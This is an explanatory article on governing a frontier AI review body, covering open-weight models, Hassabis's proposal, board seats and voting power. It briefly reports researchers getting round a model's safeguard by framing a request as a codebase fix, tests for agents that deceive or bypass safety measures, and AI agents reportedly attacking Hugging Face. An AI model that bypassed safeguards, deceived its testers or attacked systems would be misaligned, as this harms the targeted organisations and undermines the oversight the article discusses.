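# Open-source developers and technical experts in a frontier AI review body, and how such a body can review openly released weights

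## What a frontier AI review body is, and what releasing weights means

A frontier AI review body is an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, or judges tests that others have run on them, before their developers release them. Several proposals for such a body appeared in 2026. The best known is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published on 14 July. It proposes that the United States set up a body funded mostly by the AI industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board.

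A frontier AI review body would face its hardest decisions over models that anyone can download. If a reviewer misjudges a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can still fix it or switch it off. Once people have downloaded a model, neither the developer nor a government can take the copies back, so the reviewer has to judge it correctly before release.

### Weights and the ways of releasing them

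A language model is a long calculation. Software splits the user's text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and runs those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to get a probability for each piece of text that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The method is fairly standard and takes little code. The weights are the numbers the software multiplies by, billions of them in a large model, and their values account for most of the difference between a strong model and a useless one.

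The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a known text, and the developer's computers measure the error and adjust each weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of words. Later, much smaller rounds of training adjust the same weights to make the model follow instructions and decline dangerous requests.

A model's weights are stored as a set of files. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The largest models are many times bigger and need expensive chips to run, though people can rent these by the hour. Anyone who has the files can run the model privately and train it further. A hospital might do this to adapt the model to its own records, and someone who wants help with a weapon might do it to remove the model's refusals. Both would use much the same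 technique, and each would end up with a derivative model, which is a model made by altering published weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the files. Users send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts, change the model or turn it off. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two models of the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. According to the South African news site TechCentral, researchers at Amazon had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but it disabled both models worldwide overnight. The order could stop use of the models only because the weights had never left Anthropic. If the company had published them, the same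 order might have ended downloads from Anthropic's own site, but it would not have affected copies already downloaded.

An open-weight model is one whose files the developer has published. The developer's filters and account bans do not apply to copies that others run, and a user with modest skill can remove the safeguards built into the model. But publication also lets outside researchers examine the model directly, companies use it without sending their data to a supplier, and small developers build on work they could not have paid for.

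Open-source AI in the strict sense requires more than open weights. The developer publishes enough, under a free licence, for others to study, change and share the whole system. That generally means releasing the training code and at least a full account of the training data as well as the weights. With only the weights, people can run and modify the model, but they cannot see how the developer built it or rebuild it themselves. Many open-weight models fall short of the strict standard because the developer keeps the data private or limits what users may do.

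In policy debates, people often use "open source" both for fully open systems and for models whose weights alone are published. The ambiguity matters little when judging danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only the weights. It matters more when someone has to fill a board seat for open source. A volunteer who maintains a fully open system and an executive whose company publishes only the weights could both claim that seat, but they may want quite different rules.

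### What a pre-release review consists of

A review starts with submission, when the developer gives the reviewer access to a model before its general release. The reviewer may get an account on the developer's service, a version with the safeguards switched off, or the weights themselves, and the type of access greatly affects what it can learn. Testing comes next. Testers might ask the model to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software, or to help with a difficult step in growing a pathogen, and compare the results with what people can already do using existing models and other tools.

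Somebody then has to turn the results into a finding. This takes judgment, because a high score on a hacking test does not settle whether the public is better off with the model released. The make-up of a board or an expert panel probably matters most at this step. The consequence of the finding may be advice to the developer, a condition on the release, a delay or a ban.

In the summer of 2026 the US government went through versions of these steps without a settled procedure. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the consequence came after the launch, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July, after negotiations and testing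 with the Commerce Department. This was a simple case of staged release, and it relied on OpenAI keeping the weights while a small group used the model.

### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wrote his essay about a month after the Anthropic order, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away. He also thinks competition between companies and between countries is pushing capabilities ahead of anyone's understanding of them. He proposes a "Standards Body", which could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for that industry.

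He took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, as his model. FINRA is private and funded by the industry, but it gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The later plans loosened this link to government.

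Industry would also provide most of the AI body's funding. Hassabis argues that the body needs a lot of money to hire world-class staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security.

A model would fall under review if it reached certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability. The body would choose the benchmarks and keep updating them. Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, keep its internal security strong, vet key staff and pay for safety research. This would apply whatever the model's country of origin and whether it was open or closed. Non-frontier models would be exempt, and Hassabis gives those of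 startups and academics as examples. TechCentral loosely summarised this as an exemption for start-ups and academic systems, but the exemption depends on the model's capability, so a startup's open-weight model would be reviewed if it reached the thresholds.

Review would be voluntary at first. Frontier Labs would share models with the body "up to 30 days before release", which sets a maximum but no minimum, so a lab could comply by sharing its model two days before launch. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas. Testers would look for deception and attempts to bypass safety measures in agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Hassabis also wants the body to check practices such as human-readable reasoning and watermarks on AI-generated images. The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would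 write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. He suggests revising the tests about every three months.

Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy the model in the US market. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the protocol was ready, or what score would count as a pass. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development across the labs.

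The essay mentions openness only in the board clause and in the phrase on covering models "whether they are open or closed". Several provisions fit closed models much better. For example, labs would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release, but a developer can do that only on its own servers, not in copies that other people hold. The phrase "deployed in the US market" is also hard to apply to a file on a foreign website. TechCentral called China the clearest gap, because Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit anything, and leading Chinese laboratories favour broad access.

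The omission is a little surprising, because he was plainly thinking about open models. He warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have today's cyber capabilities and pose far more serious biological and nuclear threats. He added that the major labs' future proprietary models would bring risks too.

### The board clause, and where "majority-independent" comes from

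Hassabis wrote only that the board would include "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". He did not say how many seats it would have, how it would vote, who would appoint its members, or whether companies and government would have their own seats.

Press accounts give more detail about the board. The earliest source for a "majority-independent" board appears to be Axios, which published its interview with Hassabis alongside the essay. According to Axios, he envisions a majority-independent board with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other credentialed experts, together with representatives of industry, government and open source. This is Axios's paraphrase, not a direct quotation. TechCentral then repeated the phrase in an article that cites Axios on other points. Claims Journal instead described a board of independent technical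 experts that would itself review the models, and did not mention open source.

He may well have told Axios that he wanted an independent majority, which would fit the rest of his plan, but this is at best a report of his intention. It also leaves unclear whether the majority would be independent of the labs, the government or both, and whether the open-source members would count towards it. FINRA's board rules show one way to settle these questions.

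### From a federal regulator to a private one

Most of the industry welcomed the essay. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported it, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a government agency with its own powers. Some people outside the industry were less enthusiastic. TechCentral noted that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued that comparable international standards bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties. The site also pointed out that the new body would leave the US government's export-control powers intact, so an administration could still act outside the protocol, as it had in June.

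A government version followed within a week. Claims Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 20 July that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded, which tests it would run and what the SEC would do with AI companies. Officials had sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. But David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, took the same release as a sign that America was hobbling itself, in part through the push for government approval of models.

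The federal route then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the same reporting. It says the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. It is unclear whether the draft order contained Bessent's plan or a successor to it.

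The three companies went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a hoped-for launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Although OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, the name, the timetable and nearly all the details come from unnamed people who spoke to one outlet, and Stan stated that The Next Web had not verified them.

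On those accounts, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but according to 李, part of the group thought it didn't have enough resources for the job. An Authority that only set standards and certified auditors would do much less than the body Hassabis described.

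Without the government, it would also lack FINRA's power to enforce its rules. The reports describe no enforcement powers, and competitors who agree on terms for releasing products can expect antitrust scrutiny. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety, and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

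The change is larger still for open-weight developers. The reports mention no equivalent of the open-source seats in Hassabis's essay. 李 reported that Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models crossed its thresholds. The membership rules were still undecided, and some people in the industry feared that open-source developers would struggle to get any role in writing the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

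The names in circulation for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI adviser in Trump's White House until June; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who heads the non-profit AI evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but had not yet contacted some of the others, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). None of the six made their name in open-source development. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed launch and no published list of board members. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains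 chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that he means to spend more time on policy.

### Agreements that set up no review body

Several other arrangements from the same months are easy to confuse with a review body. The closest in name is the White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed on 29 September. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those internal controls are due, and the companies "will aim" to have an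 independent board committee review compliance.

Each company uses its own board and hires the auditor. The milestones from the December meeting don't require developers to submit a model to an outside reviewer before release, or give any outsider the power to hold back a release. That may help explain why Meta and Nvidia could sign after their chief executives had opposed the draft order.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, is older than all of these plans. It is an industry-supported non-profit that identifies good practice, promotes research and helps its members share information, and it does not clear models for release.

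Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration from November, and agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez's quarrel with the three American labs is over who controls the testing. He had made a similar point in September, when he wrote that nobody disputed the need for guardrails.

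## Dividing the seats and votes

Hassabis left the division of seats and votes open. The founders of a review body must decide which groups get seats, how many each gets, whether a seat carries a vote or only the right to speak, and whether its holder sits on the governing board or an advisory panel. They must also decide how large a majority a decision needs. Most public argument is about who gets a seat, but the majority rule can matter more. On a board of 15, two open-source seats can have no voting power, or as much as three seats for closed developers, depending on whether a decision takes eight votes or ten.

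No existing body reviews frontier models under a board of this kind, so the comparisons come from securities regulation, a California bill that never became law, the EU's AI Act and American advisory committees.

### Who gets seats, and how many

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, has unusually exact board rules. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* provides for 16 to 25 governors and requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. Ten seats go to industry. Small brokerage firms elect three of these governors, mid-size firms one and large firms three. Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, a small firm has at most 150 registered persons (roughly, its licensed staff) and a large firm has 500 or more. The other three industry seats are appointed, and a notice in the Federal Register (2008) reserves them for people from the New York Stock Exchange floor, from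 investment companies, and from financial planning or insurance businesses. The chief executive also has a seat.

Separate seats for each size class stop the large firms from taking all seven elected places. An AI body could copy this by giving closed and open-weight developers separate seats, so that three closed laboratories couldn't speak for the whole industry.

But fixed shares also cause resentment. BrokeAndBroker, a blog critical of FINRA, calls the system gerrymandering because small firms make up over 91% of the membership and hold 3 of 24 seats. The number of employees could also be a fair measure, since one large brokerage can employ more people than a hundred small ones. An AI body would probably face the same dispute. Open-source projects might get most of the seats if the body allocated them by the number of people who build and maintain models, but they would get few if it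 went by the number of models above the frontier threshold.

FINRA's public governors can outnumber its industry governors without being a majority of the board. With ten industry seats filled, the public governors need at least 11 to outnumber them, and the chief executive brings the total to 22, which was the size of the board when FINRA announced one year's election results. If a decision takes more than half of all the governors, 11 public governors can't pass anything without the chief executive or someone from industry. The "majority-independent" board that Axios attributed to Hassabis could have more independent members than industry members, or more independent members than everyone else put together, and the independent members would have control only in the second case.

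The closest American attempt to create a board for frontier AI was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. The final text would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It reserved one seat for "a member of the open-source community", one for the AI industry, and one each for experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The governor would have appointed these five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members from any field.

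Five of the nine seats therefore go to people with defined technical expertise, and one to open source. The bill also bars anyone with a financial interest in an entity that the board regulates, which considerably narrows who can fill the two developer seats. An employee with shares in a company that trains covered models could hardly qualify for either, and an executive from a large open-weight developer would be excluded. The industry member would probably come from a firm that uses or adapts models, and the open-source member from a university, a foundation or a small project.

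The tenure rules are in tension with this. Members must not take instructions from anyone, yet each serves "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them. A governor who disliked the open-source member's votes could have replaced that member.

Under the final text, the board would mainly have approved rules written by another agency, including the computing thresholds that decide which models the law covers, the auditing requirements, and guidance on preventing serious harm. This role is narrower than the board's name suggests, although a California State Assembly committee analysis describes it as a new agency to oversee the development of frontier models. The board would not have tested models or voted on individual releases, which may be why a ban on financial interests was enough, without any rule on when members must stand aside.

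The federal government meanwhile tried a much looser design. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Alphabet, along with a governor, a mayor and other experts, according to CryptoSlate's *US government appoints Sam Altman, other tech execs*. CryptoSlate wrongly reported that the chief executives of all the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies were on the board. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, had no seat. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said he had deliberately left out social media companies.

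Critics at the time complained that technology executives dominated the board and that nobody on it represented open source. The second complaint was slightly overstated, because IBM's chief executive was a member and IBM had founded an alliance with Meta to promote open AI a few months earlier. But he was there to speak for IBM. A board can include someone sympathetic to open models without including anyone whom open-source developers chose or could remove.

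The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. The Act sets no quotas and doesn't list the groups that must be represented. In 1989 consumer advocates challenged a federal food-safety committee that had no consumer representative. They lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, where one of the three judges thought the law gave courts no workable standard for judging balance. Open-source developers who relied on the same words would have a weak case. The Act also covers only committees that advise the federal government, so it would not bind a private body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Any seats for open-source developers there will have to come from the Authority's own by-laws.

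### A vote, or only a voice

A body can hear from a group without giving it any power to decide. The EU's AI Act separates experts from interested parties and lets both advise but not decide. The European Commission selects the members of the Act's scientific panel for their technical knowledge, and they must be independent of AI providers. If the panel thinks a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can then investigate.

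Interested parties sit in a separate advisory forum. The Act requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial side, small companies and others. It names industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia as groups to include. Open-source developers have no category of their own, so they have to join under one of these. A volunteer project could fit under civil society, and a company like Mistral under industry, where it would compete with closed developers for places.

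*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford, sets out a similar separation in more detail. The proposed panel would write reports on AI for the United Nations. It would not review releases, but a body that does could use the same structure. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government sits at the centre. Large and small companies sit in an industry council, and civil society has a separate one. Both councils meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Each working group under the committee can include up to three people with outside ties, on the grounds that some current knowledge exists only inside companies.

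Under the Oxford design, each council's only formal power is to add a footnote to the annual report, and its members must agree unanimously to do so. If open-source developers shared the industry council with closed laboratories, a single laboratory could keep their objection out of the report. Any member state, however, can add a dissenting footnote on its own. A review body that borrowed this structure could easily fix the problem by giving open-source developers their own council or by letting any member publish a dissent.

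The Frontier Model Forum planned a weaker version of the advisory role. When the Forum started, its *Our purpose* promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to help guide its strategy, while the member companies stayed in charge. At FINRA, the non-voting seats go to senior leaders instead. Under FINRA's *Qualifications*, which covers the board of its regulatory subsidiary, the parent company's chairman and chief executive sit without a vote, while at least a fifth of the directors must come from the seats for small, mid-size and large firms. So a non-voting seat needn't be a mark of low status, and it can let powerful people take part in discussions without giving them a say in the decision.

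Advice is most useful when the people who decide have to respond to it. An open-source adviser might notice that a proposed test assumes the developer can patch the model after release, and a decent board would change the test. If the board ignores the point, the adviser can do little except complain in public. Advisers are also easy to remove. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including those on its AI board.

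### What a seat is worth under different majorities

Suppose a review body has 15 voting seats, with eight held by independent experts, three by closed developers, two by open-source representatives and two by government officials. Assume for now that each group votes as a bloc.

If a decision takes eight votes, a simple majority, the eight experts can pass anything by voting together. The other seven members cannot stop them or pass anything on their own. The open-source representatives may still persuade people, but their votes cannot change the result when the experts all agree.

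If a decision takes 10 votes, the experts need the support of any one other group. Closed developers have three votes where two would be enough, so their extra seat gives them no advantage. If a decision takes 12 votes, the experts need any two of the other three groups.

The Banzhaf index measures each group's voting power. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in 1965 to show that three of the six members of a county board in New York State could never affect an outcome, although they held 5 of its 30 votes between them. The index covers every combination of yes votes that would pass a motion. A group is critical to a combination if the motion would fail when that group alone switched to no. A group's share of the power is the number of times it is critical, divided by the total for all the groups.

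There are 16 possible combinations of the four blocs. Seven of these combinations win when ten votes are needed, each made up of the experts and at least one other group. The experts are critical in all seven. The open-source representatives, the closed developers and the officials are each critical only when they are the experts' sole partner, because in larger combinations the experts would still have another partner. The experts therefore hold seven of the ten critical positions, and each of the other groups holds one.

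When 12 votes are needed, only four combinations win. The experts are critical in all four. Each other group is critical in the two where it is one of exactly two groups joining the experts. The total is again ten, now split four, two, two and two. The table gives the same calculation for every possible rule for this board.

| Votes needed | What it takes to pass a motion | Experts (8 seats) | Closed developers (3) | Open source (2) | Officials (2) |
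|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Experts alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 10 | Experts and any other group | 7/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 11 | Experts and closed developers, or experts and both small groups | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 12 | Experts and any two other groups | 4/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| 13 | Experts, closed developers and one small group | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 14 or 15 | Everyone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

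The rows for 11 and 13 matter most to a negotiator. A threshold of 11 gives closed developers three times the weight of the open-source representatives, though it could look like a harmless compromise between 10 and 12. At 13, the closed developers' three seats are enough to block any decision, as are the experts' eight. An open-source group that had won two seats could lose most of their value through a late change to the voting rule.

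The wording of the motion matters as much as the number of votes required. If the board needs 12 votes to hold a model back, any two of the smaller groups can let it through by voting no, but if it needs 12 votes to clear a model, the same two groups can block it. Under the second rule, closed developers and officials could together prevent the release of an open-weight model even if every expert and both open-source representatives supported it. A high majority requirement favors the default outcome when the board fails to agree, so the by-laws have to state that default.

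Real experts won't always vote together. Suppose ten votes are needed and one of the eight experts dissents. The other seven can still win with just the closed developers' three votes, but adding only the open-source representatives' two votes brings them to nine. A single dissent therefore ends the equality between the two developer groups. If the experts split five to three under the same rule, the five need both the closed developers and one of the small groups.

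In the extreme case, each expert could vote independently while the other three groups stay as blocs. The same count over all combinations then gives the open-source representatives a share of about 13% whether the rule is eight, ten or 12 votes, very close to their share of the seats. The closed developers' share is about 22% at eight votes, 20% at ten and 16% at 12. So a simple majority, which made the open-source votes worthless when the experts voted as a bloc, gives them roughly proportional influence when the experts vote independently. Open-source developers might reasonably care more about whether the experts hold varied views than about getting a third seat.

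The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, which is a serious weakness. Closed developers and national-security officials may often agree about open weights, and a group whose support nobody needs has little power whatever its score. The score is still a good check on claims about seat numbers. FINRA's board has 22 seats, held by 11 public governors, ten industry governors and a chief executive. Under a simple majority, the index gives the public bloc three-fifths of the power. The ten industry governors, as a bloc, get one-fifth, the same as the chief executive, who has one vote. In practice, small and large brokerages disagree, so the industry governors don't vote as one bloc, and individual governors' votes can affect the outcome.

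### How to recognise a token seat

The voting rule is the first thing to check. If a member's vote could never change a result under any plausible split of the board, the seat only lets its holder speak. SB 1047 comes close to this for its open-source member. Five of the board's nine members would have been experts, who would have had a majority whenever they agreed, so the open-source member's vote could have mattered only when the experts disagreed.

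A group can hold its full number of votes and still have no say over who joins the board or which questions come up. BrokeAndBroker complained that FINRA's seven-member nominating committee, which picks candidates for the board, had no small-firm governor on it. Similarly, an open-source representative on a review body could vote on the final recommendation but have no part in choosing the tests, or get only a summary when other members get the full results. Security may justify keeping some details of a biological test from most of the board, but a rule that keeps them from the open-source members alone is harder to justify.

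The person in the seat may not fit its label, either. Under FINRA's by-laws, whether someone counts as industry depends only on the past year, although a public governor must also have no material business relationship with a brokerage. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* found that many public governors had joined after long careers in the securities industry, and that people known mainly as investor advocates rarely got a place. PIABA's members are lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokerages, so it has an interest in the issue, but the governors' careers are a matter of record. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes a related risk, "composition drift", in which the changing interests of a board's public members gradually pull it away from the public's priorities. An open-source seat could drift in the same way if its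 holder's employer stopped publishing weights, unless the seat's eligibility rules covered that case.

Who can remove the holder of a seat also matters. FINRA's small firms elect their own governors, who answer to those firms at the next election. A representative whom the closed laboratories had picked and could decline to reappoint would have good reason to avoid disagreeing with them.

After a year or two, an observer could check how often the open-source members had dissented, whether the board had replied to them in writing, and whether any test or condition had changed as a result. The replies are probably more telling than the number of dissents, because a member who has never dissented may just agree with the board.

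### Seats for developers, or a board without them

One reason to give developers seats is their knowledge. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the ability to test frontier systems properly is scarce and increasingly concentrated in private companies. People who publish weights know things that closed laboratories have less reason to learn, such as how quickly users modify a model and which safeguards survive. Another reason is that, as long as review is voluntary, an open-weight developer has little incentive to submit a model to a board on which its competitors vote and it doesn't.

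Conflicts of interest are also an argument for leaving developers out altogether. A closed laboratory that sells access to a model loses money when someone releases a comparable one for free. If its employee votes to delay the free model, nobody can tell whether the vote was about safety. An open-weight company has the opposite interest, so its vote for a release is no easier to trust. Voting members might also see confidential test results on a rival's unreleased model. Adding more open-source seats balances the two interests, but both sides still have a stake in the result.

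Some proposals would keep the power to decide away from companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, notes that Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that certifies aircraft. In November 2026, Australia announced that it would pass a law creating a regulator that could enforce safety duties on frontier companies, including a duty to allow independent evaluation. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), much is undecided, including which companies and models the rules would cover.

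Officials are not automatically neutral, however. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has had no permanent leader for months and has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics told the news agency that politics or deference to the industry could then influence the findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A board made up only of government appointees would replace the risk of bias from industry members with the risk of bias from officials.

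Others want a wider mix of members. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes that industry and civil society write standards for how companies behave, while governments oversee the process and enforce the result. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the planned Standards Authority has no equivalent overseer. The SEC can overrule FINRA when its board goes wrong. Without such oversight, preventing capture would depend entirely on who sits on the Authority's board, and a mistake in dividing the seats would be much harder to correct.

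The best arrangement probably depends on what the board is voting on. Open-source representatives should vote on rules about thresholds and test methods, because these rules apply to everyone and people who have only worked with closed models could easily write them badly for open weights. In the illustrative board, requiring nine or ten of the 15 votes would prevent the experts from acting alone and either group of developers from blocking a rule by itself. When the vote is on whether a particular model may be released, every developer on the board either competes with the applicant or hopes for the same treatment later. For those votes, it seems better for both groups of developers to give up their votes but still be heard, with a right to see the evidence and get a written answer to their objections.

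One drawback of this split is that somebody who sets a threshold can determine the outcome for a particular model without voting on it, so developers' interests would still affect individual cases through the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a stricter approach to this stage, which would bar industry money from the writing of safety specifications and leave companies to pay for shared testing tools. Open-source representatives could still vote on the rules under that restriction, provided their pay doesn't come from a company with a model near the threshold.

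## Choosing people to represent open-source developers

FINRA's small firms can elect their own governors because every brokerage has to register, so FINRA knows who the voters are. Open-source AI has no such register and no single organisation that could pick a representative. The people involved also want quite different things from a review.

Three groups defended open models in Washington within six days in July 2026. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to two senior officials on behalf of start-ups that rely on foreign open-weight models. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* put the number of start-ups at over 200, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* put it at 179. Two days later 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Cybersecurity Dive reported that 37 companies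 launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with much the same aim.

The companies' letter had more than 270 signatories within two weeks, according to AI Central. OpenAI signed within days, although its main business is selling access to closed models. Members of such a broad coalition can agree that Washington shouldn't restrict open weights too early, but they would probably agree on much less if a review body asked them how to test a model or when to delay its release.

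### The groups an open-source seat would cover

Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI all publish some weights, and each has other business to protect. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run open models. Firms like these would probably want to keep deciding model by model what to publish, and would resist any rule that treats publication as suspect in itself. The July signatories did accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", according to the text in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI also have knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, because they build both open and closed models and can compare them.

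Mistral and the American start-up Reflection AI depend much more on their open releases. If a company's main product is a set of published weights, a refusal can leave it without that product, and even a month's delay can hurt. These firms would want short, fixed deadlines and a guarantee that competitors on the board won't see their unreleased work. They know what customers do with models that run on the customers' own servers, which a company that only runs a closed service has little chance to learn. Mistral doesn't fit the category perfectly, since it has kept some of its models closed.

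The non-profit laboratories include the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle and EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers. Of all these groups, they come closest to open-source AI in the strict sense. Their models are usually well below the frontier, and they mainly want procedures that a small staff could follow and thresholds that don't class research models as frontier models. They can also retrain a model with part of the data removed and see which abilities disappear, which helps when a board wants to know where a dangerous ability came from. However, they have less experience with the very large models that a board would review.

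Hosts store or run models that others have made. Hugging Face is the best-known site for downloading them. Firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run open models on their own servers and charge for access. A host would want to know what it must do if a reviewer finds a danger in files it already stores, and it would not want to inspect every upload. Hosts can see which models people download and adapt.

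Hugging Face also has experience defending itself with these tools. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails failed to identify the company as the victim. The staff then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, gave this account to CNBC, whose report Formosa Deportiva republished as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. It is one company's account of one incident, but a board that looked only at misuse could easily miss that safeguards can hinder defenders.

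The Linux Foundation runs shared software projects for companies that otherwise compete, and the Open Source Initiative maintains widely used definitions of open-source software and open-source AI. Neither is primarily a model developer, but both know licences and how to run a project that no one firm controls. They would want rules that preserve people's freedom to study, change and share a system and that don't give volunteers duties designed for companies. In *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), the Open Source Initiative, as policy lead of the Carnegie Mellon University-led Open Forum for AI, backed calls for more American open models. Because it has already taken a position, a board shouldn't treat it as neutral.

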